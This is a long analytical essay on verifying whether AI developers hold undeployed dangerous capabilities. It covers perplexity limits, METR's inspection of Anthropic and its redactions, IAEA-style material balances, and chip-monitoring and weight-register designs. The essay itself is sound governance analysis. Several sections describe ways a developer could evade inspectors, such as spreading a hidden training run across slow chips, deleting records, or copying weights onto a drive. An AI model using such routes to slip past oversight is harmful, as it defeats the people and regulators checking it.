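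A more accurate model can even have a worse perplexity score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. On ten yes-or-no questions, a cautious model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on seven and 0.4 on three, for a log-perplexity of 0.63 (lower is better). A bolder model might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight and 0.01 on two, for a log-perplexity of 0.93. The bolder model gets more questions right, but its two confident mistakes give it the worse score. PYMNTS reported a similar objection from researchers at Google DeepMind.

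Suleyman placed Microsoft's MAI-2 Base in the same perplexity range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI treats Sol as High for cyber risk. If perplexity were a reliable stand-in for capability, Microsoft would have a latent cyber capability of about the same strength, even if it had done little work to bring it out. That is a good reason to test the model carefully, but it isn't enough to conclude that Microsoft possesses the capability, because the two companies may have trained on different material, and further training might bring out different skills.

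### What perplexity misses

The most serious limitation is that perplexity leaves out whatever developers add after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Tools and harnesses don't lower it either.

OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set in 2023 slightly above GPT-4's score might have done almost nothing to slow the company's progress over those years.

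Perplexity has become more informative since then, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The company attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI. But the gains could shift back to training done after pretraining, and perplexity would again miss them.

A low score is therefore better evidence of capability than a high score is of safety. If Larkfield's base model scored 0.76 on a comparable test, a regulator would have good reason to require strong protection for the weights and a thorough test of the model's cyber skills. A score of 0.90 would not show that the model was safe, because GPT-4's successors became much more capable from a similar starting point. The regulator would still have to look at the harness, the attack exercises and any further training.

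Pachocki's proposal is also unfinished. He has not suggested a first limit or a date for one. International Business Times, citing Reuters, reported that he had not specified the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would check that developers had met it. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities and has not published comparable scores. It recently went public, and Mowshowitz thinks securities rules may prevent it from publishing any before 14 December.

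## What outside inspectors have been able to see

A published score covers only the models a developer has decided to mention. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study unreleased models and internal records that outsiders rarely see. METR had no legal power to demand this access, and it was measuring the speed of Anthropic's research, not whether the company possessed a dangerous capability. Its work is still some of the best evidence of what an inspector inside a company could learn about undeployed models.

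### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, because a large enough speedup could produce extreme capabilities with little warning. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

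Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes METR's list of the information it could use. METR had test scores for internal models, figures for training compute, data on how efficient training had become, staff surveys, and internal documents about research done by AI alone. It also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

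METR learned of four unreleased models. One, "Unreleased 2022", was several years old. The Indian Express reported that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, so METR was probably still at the company when Model 4 was finished. An inspector who waited for a release would not have known about any of the four.

### What the unreleased models changed

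METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 is well within METR's interval. But Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out one explanation of the trend, that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He argues that anyone who saw only the released models could have explained the data that way.

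The estimate also depended on how METR did the calculation. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower result. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

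Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But the index mostly covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, so a rising score does not show that any of the unreleased models could attack a network or help someone make a virus.

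### A public figure and a private one

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

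The public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the figure was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference could affect Anthropic's duties under its own rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

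In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Outside reviewers can evidently test whether a developer's statements are correct, and will sometimes publish unfavourable findings.

### Taking METR's word for it

The public can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings. It published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its staff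 disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive. He said publishing them could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

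Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. A company preparing to sell shares would want to protect its research methods even if they posed no danger. Reviewers can help by judging the redactions. In an October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. But METR's review of the February 2026 report did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

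Anthropic also invited METR voluntarily. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. A reviewer that needs a company's permission to return has some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's findings don't suggest that it went easy on Anthropic, but a company that expected worse findings might not have invited anyone.

### Whether there could have been a Model 5

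METR did not try to show that Anthropic had no other unreleased models, and could not have done so. It knew about the models Anthropic told it about, and knew those only by codenames chosen for the assessment. It understood that the company used different names internally. These codenames would not reveal a gap in a series, as a company's own names or job numbers might.

Nothing in METR's findings suggests that Anthropic hid a model. Anthropic's incentives are unclear, since a company about to go public might want to seem to be progressing fast, while one close to its own safety threshold might not. If Anthropic had a stronger model that METR never saw, METR's estimate of 1.9 could be too low, and its researchers couldn't have known this from the scores they were given.

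One simple way to address completeness is to ask the company. In 2025 OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about its GPT-5 model, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the answers with making METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. A checklist could ask Larkfield whether it held any other model above a certain size, any copy with further training, or any chips leased through another company. If Larkfield lied, a court could later examine the specific false answer. But inspectors would still be relying on Larkfield's word, and an honest manager might not know about a copy that an engineer had kept.

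### How the IAEA checked South Africa

The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. South Africa declared its nuclear material to the agency that autumn, but President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. The inspectors had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had made, although the bombs no longer existed and the government had destroyed many of the design documents.

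South Africa let the inspectors go almost anywhere they asked. The inspectors studied years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, and visited the sites where the bombs had been made and stored.

They also calculated a material balance. All the uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant has to leave in either the enriched product or the waste, apart from small amounts that stay in the equipment. Inspectors who know the amount of uranium fed in, and the share of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, can therefore work out how much product the plant should have made:

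**product = feed × (feed share − waste share) / (product share − waste share)**

Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and enriched some of it to 90%. If the waste contained 0.40% uranium-235, the plant should have made about 347 kg of product. If the waste contained 0.42%, it should have made about 325 kg. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in old waste measurements could thus conceal 22 kg of bomb-grade uranium, close to what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

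South Africa's figures did not balance at first. After more work on the records, the inspectors judged the remaining difference to be within the normal uncertainty for such data. The agency reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, which is a weaker claim than saying it was complete.

### What would work for AI

Most of these methods have some counterpart for AI.

| Method in South Africa | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
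|---|---|---|
| Operating records | Logs of training runs, chip leases and electricity bills | The developer writes many of the records and could alter them |
| Interviews | Interviews with researchers and the staff who run the computers | Each person may know only part of the work |
| Material balance | Comparing the computing available with the computing that declared work used | Small training runs disappear in the error |
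| Site visits and samples | Visits to offices and data centres | Weights leave no physical trace, and copies may be elsewhere |

METR used interviews and had figures for training compute, which are some of the inputs needed for a computing balance. None of the assessment's published findings is based on one.

At the speed assumed earlier, Larkfield's 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year. Training a new base model with 10²⁵ operations would take 4% of that, and an inspector with good records would have a fair chance of noticing that much computing missing from the balance. But turning the existing model into a capable attacker might take only 10²³ operations. If the records left 1% of the year's computing unexplained, that would be enough for 25 such runs. To rule out one run, an inspector would have to account for all but 0.04% of the year's computing.

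A computing balance is therefore much better at finding a secret base model than secret further training. It would miss a copied model, because copying takes almost no computing.

South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons programme and wanted other countries to believe that it had. An AI developer that is still building models has to keep changing them and its records, so an inspector's conclusion would soon be out of date.

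### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis, as part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that their access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

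This arrangement is separate from the 11-week assessment, which Anthropic and METR had begun planning earlier in the year. Its terms are better for the public because METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may make limited redactions, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

METR's earlier work under other terms makes the improvement clearer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see the models' written reasoning for a review in early 2026, according to backlist's summary of *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an online connection for only ten business days before its release, and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

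| Arrangement | What METR could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but could not edit the report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 test, September 2026 | The model, for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then signed off |
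| Acceleration assessment, August to October 2026 | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded evaluators, from October 2026 | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited redactions in listed areas, with no prior approval |

An evaluator who works at Larkfield every day might hear about a new model at lunch, or notice that a large block of chips was busy with a job nobody had mentioned. A visitor who sees only what the company has prepared would be less likely to learn these things. The evaluator could also notice assembly as it began, which would give outsiders more time to respond than a quarterly report would.

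But six people cannot watch everything in a large company, and having the same access as the risk team doesn't help if managers keep a project from that team too. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, just as Iran ended the IAEA's inspections. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's wider call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, but that support does not by itself give evaluators access to those companies.

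### What public bodies can demand

Several governments also test models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, and it has lost early access to some American ones. A foreign institute can lose access even if the developer wants to cooperate. The June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, for instance, would on its face have applied to British testers.

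The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. If a provider refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

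These powers would be useful against a company that admitted having a model but refused to let anyone test it. They would be less useful for Larkfield, because the Act may not apply to a base model that stays in storage, and the Commission would have to know about a model before it could ask to evaluate it. A model developed in another country and never offered in Europe would be the hardest to reach.

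### Staff who report concerns

Employees are often best placed to reveal something missing from a declaration. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and details of the country's secret weapons work to a British newspaper. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. Employees of AI companies have told reporters about unreleased models, usually anonymously, which protects them but makes their claims hard to check.

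California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The EU runs a reporting channel for the AI Act, and its general whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the Act since August 2026.

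California's whistleblower protection is limited for someone who knows only about the parts of a capability. Suppose a Larkfield engineer tells the attorney general that the company holds a strong model, a harness, attack exercises and plenty of chips. If holding them is lawful, she has not reported a breach, and she may struggle to show a specific danger if nobody has combined the parts. If her job is to maintain the storage servers, she may not be a protected employee, even though she is the most likely to notice an extra copy of the weights.

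A duty to declare the parts would help a whistleblower, because leaving one off the form would be a breach she could report. It would also let an inspector ask staff about specific items. An employee may be more willing to confirm that a model is missing from a list than to accuse her employer of endangering the public.

### Assurance and secrecy

Even an honest developer may refuse an inspection that would clear it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem has prevented many arms agreements. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons to be sure the other is complying. But what an inspector sees may also help the inspector's side attack, for example by showing where the weapons are or how well the other side defends them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures one side without making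 the other unsafe.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed to enter sites belonging to the security services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. Access that could have shown he was complying could also have helped his enemies find him. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the competition between great powers before the Second World War and in the Cold War.

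AI makes the trade-off severe in some ways. An inspector who can copy a model's weights can take the whole model, and one who understands how a company trains its models may be able to explain the method to a rival in an afternoon. Coe and Vaynman argue that disclosure hurts the side that discloses. If McCandlish's defence of the redactions is right, disclosure may also make everyone less safe by helping other developers build dangerous models sooner.

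METR's assessment avoided part of the problem by having a third party see Anthropic's secrets and share only its conclusion with the public. This can work for an American company when readers trust an American non-profit. But the Chinese government would have little reason to accept METR's word about Anthropic, and the US government would probably not accept a Chinese reviewer's word about a Chinese developer.

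Daley proposes letting an inspector learn whether a developer is keeping to an agreement without learning how it built its models. Nuclear experts have worked on a similar idea for inspecting warheads. The inspector puts a warhead in front of a radiation detector with an information barrier, which hides the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The light shows whether the object matches what its owner declared, without revealing its design.

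For Larkfield, the equivalent might be a program that runs on the company's own computers, reads its training records, and reports only whether any run used more than a permitted amount of computing. Both sides could examine the program beforehand, and Larkfield's code, data and methods would stay private. METR's estimate would be harder to produce this way, because it depended on experts interpreting several kinds of conflicting evidence. Whether Larkfield's parts add up to a dangerous capability is also too complex a question for a yes or no answer.

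Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Larkfield would worry that the program was revealing more than its answer, and the inspector would worry that Larkfield had changed the program or given it false records. The nuclear version has the same problem, but the inspector can at least stand next to the warhead. A program that reads training records can correctly clear every run it checks and still miss one on chips that Larkfield never connected.

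## How monitoring schemes would detect undeployed capability

Published designs for monitoring AI generally start by finding the chips, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about. The designs were mainly meant to address large training runs and governments that might cheat on a treaty. A company that holds the parts of a capability without joining them is a different problem, and the designs would detect some of those parts much better than others.

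### Four published designs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways one government could check another's AI work. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over several sites. Few companies make the chips, so governments could follow them from the factory. Most of the methods would take years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology in the meantime. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre in person if the chips cannot yet report their own location.

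Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses. To show that a declaration is correct, inspectors would confirm that the declared work happened as described and that it followed the rules. To show that it is complete, they would confirm that the declared chips did no other large jobs and that there were no large groups of undeclared chips. The paper describes six layers of checking, each of which could in principle do all of this:

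- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The design covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold to avoid intruding on smaller users, and accept that smaller jobs might go undetected. Larkfield's attack training used 20,000 chips for only 3.5 hours, far below the threshold.

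Also in 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined what governments could verify under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could split training among small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms might quickly raise what a given number of chips can do, and that treaties might have to cover even secret military uses. They concluded that nobody could yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. One approach would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in every data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

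The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most specific design, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³, and it requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Before any run above 10²², a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larkfield's assumed run of 10²³ operations is exactly at the limit for further training, so it would be allowed, but only with approval. If the model needed only 10²¹ operations, the low end of the range considered earlier, Larkfield could train it without telling anyone.

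The designs agree on much, but they are not independent, because Aaron Scher helped write three of them and Miles Brundage helped write two.

### A combined scheme in five steps

Inspectors would first count the chips. Under the MIRI draft, Larkfield's government would have 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with its location, the number and type of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Inspectors would check the list against the machines, and cameras could show whether any chips left the building. Other monitors would track new chips from the factory until a registered data centre installed them.

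Larkfield would then declare what its chips had done. For a training run, it would record the code, the data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. For ordinary use, it would record which model ran, the users' prompts and the model's outputs. These records would contain the company's most valuable secrets, so Larkfield would keep them encrypted or in a secured facility where an agreed program could examine them. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

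Larkfield could leave a job out of its declaration, so inspectors would also need evidence other than the company's own statements. A chip with suitable security features could sign a record of each job, and if the security held, Larkfield could not forge or delete a record. A network tap could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use.

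This step needs the most new hardware. Several chip designers, including Nvidia, had announced or built some of the necessary security features by 2025, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined government. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The most revealing network taps would require redesigning the equipment around the chips. Power sensors are simpler, but their readings don't translate precisely into a number of operations, because a chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the job.

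Next, inspectors would choose segments of the recorded work at random and run them again. For a segment of training, they would load one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next recorded checkpoint. For ordinary use, they would send the same requests to the same model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

Both sides would have to trust the chips that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that the inspectors supply and operate, in a building where Larkfield's side controls the exits and outgoing connections. The inspectors could then rely on the result, and Larkfield could be confident that little besides that result would leave the building.

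Repeating work exactly is hard because computers round off numbers, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. A dishonest developer could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file, or declare the same job twice and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues described possible defences, such as requiring training data to be in a random order that the developer can't choose, but researchers had tested few of them.

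Finally, inspectors would investigate anything that did not match. A faulty chip can spoil a result, so they might begin by asking Larkfield for an explanation. If they weren't satisfied, they could visit the site, interview staff, demand closer monitoring or have the cluster paused. The MIRI draft puts more of the burden on the owner, who must switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about it.

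Whistleblowers could help at every step. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit wouldn't stand out. They counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, many of whom could presumably have reported a violation. But a few people could train an existing model on existing exercises in an afternoon, and a small, loyal team might keep that secret.

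| Step | What was usable in mid-2025 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Inspections, cameras, sales records | Secure chips that can report their own location |
| Declare workloads | Ordinary record-keeping | Secure ways to examine secret code and data |
| Record what ran | Basic power meters, with large errors | Tamper-resistant chip records, better sensors and network taps |
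| Re-run samples | Small experiments | Clusters that both sides trust, and reliable tests for faked records |
| Investigate | Interviews, site visits, whistleblower programmes | No new hardware, but governments would have to grant access |

### How many segments inspectors would have to check

Suppose hidden work fills a fraction f of the recorded segments. One random check would miss it with probability 1 − f, so the chance that k checks would catch it is:

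**1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

If f is 1%, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden segment.

Larkfield's attack training would be harder to find. Its 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²³ operations would use about 0.16% of that, and inspectors would need about 1,900 checks for the same 95% chance of detecting it. The table compares this run with runs at the two MIRI thresholds. The last column assumes each segment is one minute of work by the whole fleet and the trusted chips are as fast as Larkfield's.

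| Hidden run | Share of 90 days' work | Checks for a 95% chance | Trusted chips needed to finish the checks in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 0.016% | about 18,600 | about 2,900 |
| 10²³ operations | 0.16% | about 1,900 | about 290 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1.6% | 185 | about 30 |

A trusted cluster of 290 chips seems practical for a company with 20,000, but one of 2,900 would be about 15% as large as the fleet it checks. Detecting a secret run of 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a new base model, would take only 18 checks.

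These figures assume that the records are complete and that inspectors always recognise a mislabelled segment when they check it. If Larkfield deleted the 3.5 hours from its records, inspectors would not find them however many of the remaining records they checked. If inspectors recognised only half of the mislabelled segments they checked, they would need about twice as many checks.

Instead of using the whole fleet for 3.5 hours, Larkfield could use 0.16% of its capacity throughout the 90 days and report that its chips had been running slightly slowly. Every segment would then contain some hidden work, but too little to notice. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its chips varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3. But spreading the run out would delay the attack model by three months, giving whistleblowers and inspectors more time.

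In 1,900 checks, inspectors could expect to hit about three segments of the hidden run. If rounding or faulty chips caused 1% of honestly reported segments to fail to match, inspectors would also have to investigate about 19 false alarms.

### What leaves a trace in chip use

The scheme would be better at catching a model at work than at finding a capability that nobody has assembled.

| Item | Trace in chip use | Would the scheme catch it? |
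|---|---|---|
| Large training run (10²⁵ operations) | Two weeks of work by the whole fleet | Very probably, on declared chips |
| Short further-training run (10²³ operations) | 3.5 hours of work by the whole fleet | Possibly, with about 1,900 good checks every 90 days, but probably after it had finished |
| Internal use at scale | Continuous work by many chips | Probably, though its purpose might be unclear |
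| Weights in storage | None until somebody loads them | No, unless someone declares or reports them |
| Harness | Little, and none until it calls a model | Not by itself |
| Dataset | None until somebody trains a model on it | Not by itself |

Large-scale internal use would show up because the developer has to account for its chips. Inspectors could rerun a sample of requests to confirm which model had answered them, which would probably have revealed the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using when METR arrived. If the rules let an agreed program read the requests, it might also detect instructions to break into computers. A small group could still escape notice, since sixteen chips are only 0.08% of Larkfield's fleet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

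Storing weights uses no AI chips. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive of that size. Larkfield could keep a second copy of its base model on a drive in a desk drawer. Satellites and power meters would not detect the copy, nor would repeating any number of segments.

A harness is ordinary software that runs mostly on ordinary processors, and its requests reach the model alongside those of other users. An inspector reading those requests might work out that a harness exists. But Larkfield could finish writing a harness on a laptop, and if it never connected the harness to the model, there would be no requests from it to read.

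A dataset is just as easy to hide. The MIRI draft would let inspectors see all the data for a training run above 10²² operations, so they would find Larkfield's attack exercises if the company declared that it was about to train on them. Until then, the exercises would be hard to find among millions of other files. Baker and colleagues chose to count chips partly because data and algorithms take up so little space.

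### Undeclared chips

On the earlier assumptions, 1,000 chips could complete Larkfield's attack training in 2.9 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden site large enough for this training might therefore be too small to find from outside.

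Tracking chips from the factory would help account for new ones. Existing chips are harder to account for because their owners bought them before anyone was keeping track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. A missing 1,000 would be about 0.025% of that total, so even a small error in sales records could hide them.

A more ambitious approach is to build chips that stop working, or slow down, unless they regularly receive a new licence. An undeclared cluster would soon be useless. Whoever issued the licences could also disable honest users' chips, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. The method would not affect the millions of chips already in use unless governments replaced or modified them.

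### Limits that go out of date

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a job that takes 10²³ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²¹ in three years. Larkfield could then run the job without approval, and inspectors would need about 50,000 checks every 90 days to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, to slow the improvements that make the limits obsolete. Such research leaves even less evidence than training does, since developing a good idea may take only a few people and small experiments.

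Baker and colleagues do not expect compute limits to work forever. They suggest using the time the limits provide to understand the newest capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for cyber capabilities, because defenders could use a strong model to repair software before most attackers had one. The extra time would not help if the first developer to assemble the capability were also the first to misuse it.

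### Finding out too late

Inspectors who check records only at the end of each 90-day period might not discover the attack training until almost three months after it finished. With smaller daily samples, they would know within a day or so. The 3.5-hour run would fill about 14% of that day's records, so 20 checks would give a 95% chance of finding it. Over 90 days, that adds up to 1,800 checks, about the same amount of work as checking at the end of the period.

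Even so, Larkfield would already have the new weights and could have copied them. A scheme that reports violations a day later can support a penalty and may deter a company that fears being caught, but the report comes too late to stop a run that lasts an afternoon.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a way to slow a training run. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little data to send, but the groups could not easily train a model together, because they would have to exchange far more data. A single group of 128 would need about 23 days to perform 10²³ operations, which would give inspectors and governments time to respond.

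This method looks unusually promising for Larkfield's case because it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. But it would also prevent Larkfield from using those chips for legitimate large-scale training, and it would become less effective as researchers found ways to train with less communication.

### Registers of weights

The MIRI draft includes one measure explicitly aimed at readiness. Governments could cap annual production of AI chips so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. Anyone can copy weights and datasets, so a similar approach to them would have to account for copying.

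Harack and colleagues have proposed a register of weights, at least in outline. Their possible mechanisms include a model registry and a way to attest to a model's fingerprint. The fingerprint could be a short code calculated from the weights file, and the code would change if anyone altered a single number in the file. Combining the register with re-running samples is an inference from these proposals. Whenever inspectors repeated a segment, they could check that the model's fingerprint was on Larkfield's list.

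The register would catch an undeclared model that somebody was running, but not one that was only in storage. Hiding a stored copy would still make the declaration false, which an employee could report. The register would also need an exemption for temporary files, because a normal training run produces a new set of weights at every step. Larkfield might have to register only models that it used for real work or kept for more than a few days.

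A register could also record each model's size, test results and perplexity, so that inspectors knew which weights needed the strongest protection.

### Sealed storage

Baker and colleagues suggest that secure chips or network taps might confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted and that only approved chips can read them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Both ideas concern models in use, so applying them to stored models is an inference, though a natural one. Stored models would be easier to monitor in some ways because nobody needs regular access to them.

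Under such a rule, Larkfield would encrypt an unused model and share control of the key with an inspector. Opening the file would require both of them, or would at least alert the inspector, so the inspector would have warning before the training began.

Sealing would suit models such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI moved to restricted storage while it investigated, but not Larkfield's base model if employees use it every day. A seal would also show only that nobody had opened the sealed copy. If an engineer had copied the weights onto a $90 drive the week before sealing, somebody else could use the model for years without breaking the seal.

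### Verified deletion

Under the MIRI draft's rules for destroying chips, inspectors watch the destruction, the technical body receives a certificate, and until then even a broken chip counts as a working one. Extending this procedure to weights is another inference. Inspectors could watch Larkfield erase a file or crush the drive that held it, and they could treat every registered copy as usable until they had seen it destroyed.

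Since another copy may survive, deletion would convince inspectors only if they had good evidence about every copy ever made. They might have that evidence if Larkfield had trained the model in a monitored data centre and the weights had never left. For a model that already exists on ordinary company servers, it is probably too late to get such evidence.

If inspectors could rule out other copies, deletion would greatly lengthen breakout time, because Larkfield would have to train a new base model before it could start the attack training. If training the base model took 10²⁵ operations, it would occupy Larkfield's whole fleet for two weeks, and 18 random checks over 90 days would probably detect it.

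### Keeping components under separate control

Some AI chips support confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined encrypted files without seeing one another's data. Baker and colleagues mainly discuss it as a way to test models without exposing secrets, but it could also keep the components of a capability apart. For example, a contractor might hold the attack exercises in encrypted form, Larkfield might hold the weights, and the chips would combine them only for a test that both companies and a regulator had approved.

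This use is an inference, and it would depend on chip security that Baker and colleagues consider unproven against governments. That security might be enough against a careless manager or a few engineers working over a weekend. Larkfield could still run approved tests to defend its network, but it could not secretly train a model on the same exercises.

Separate control works best for a component that would be hard to replace. For biological weapons, that might be a specialist dataset like the one that cost more than $200,000 to create for the filtering experiments. Larkfield's harness is a poor candidate because its programmers could write another. The exercises would also lose their value as a barrier if the people who wrote them still worked at Larkfield, since they could write new ones without using any AI chips.
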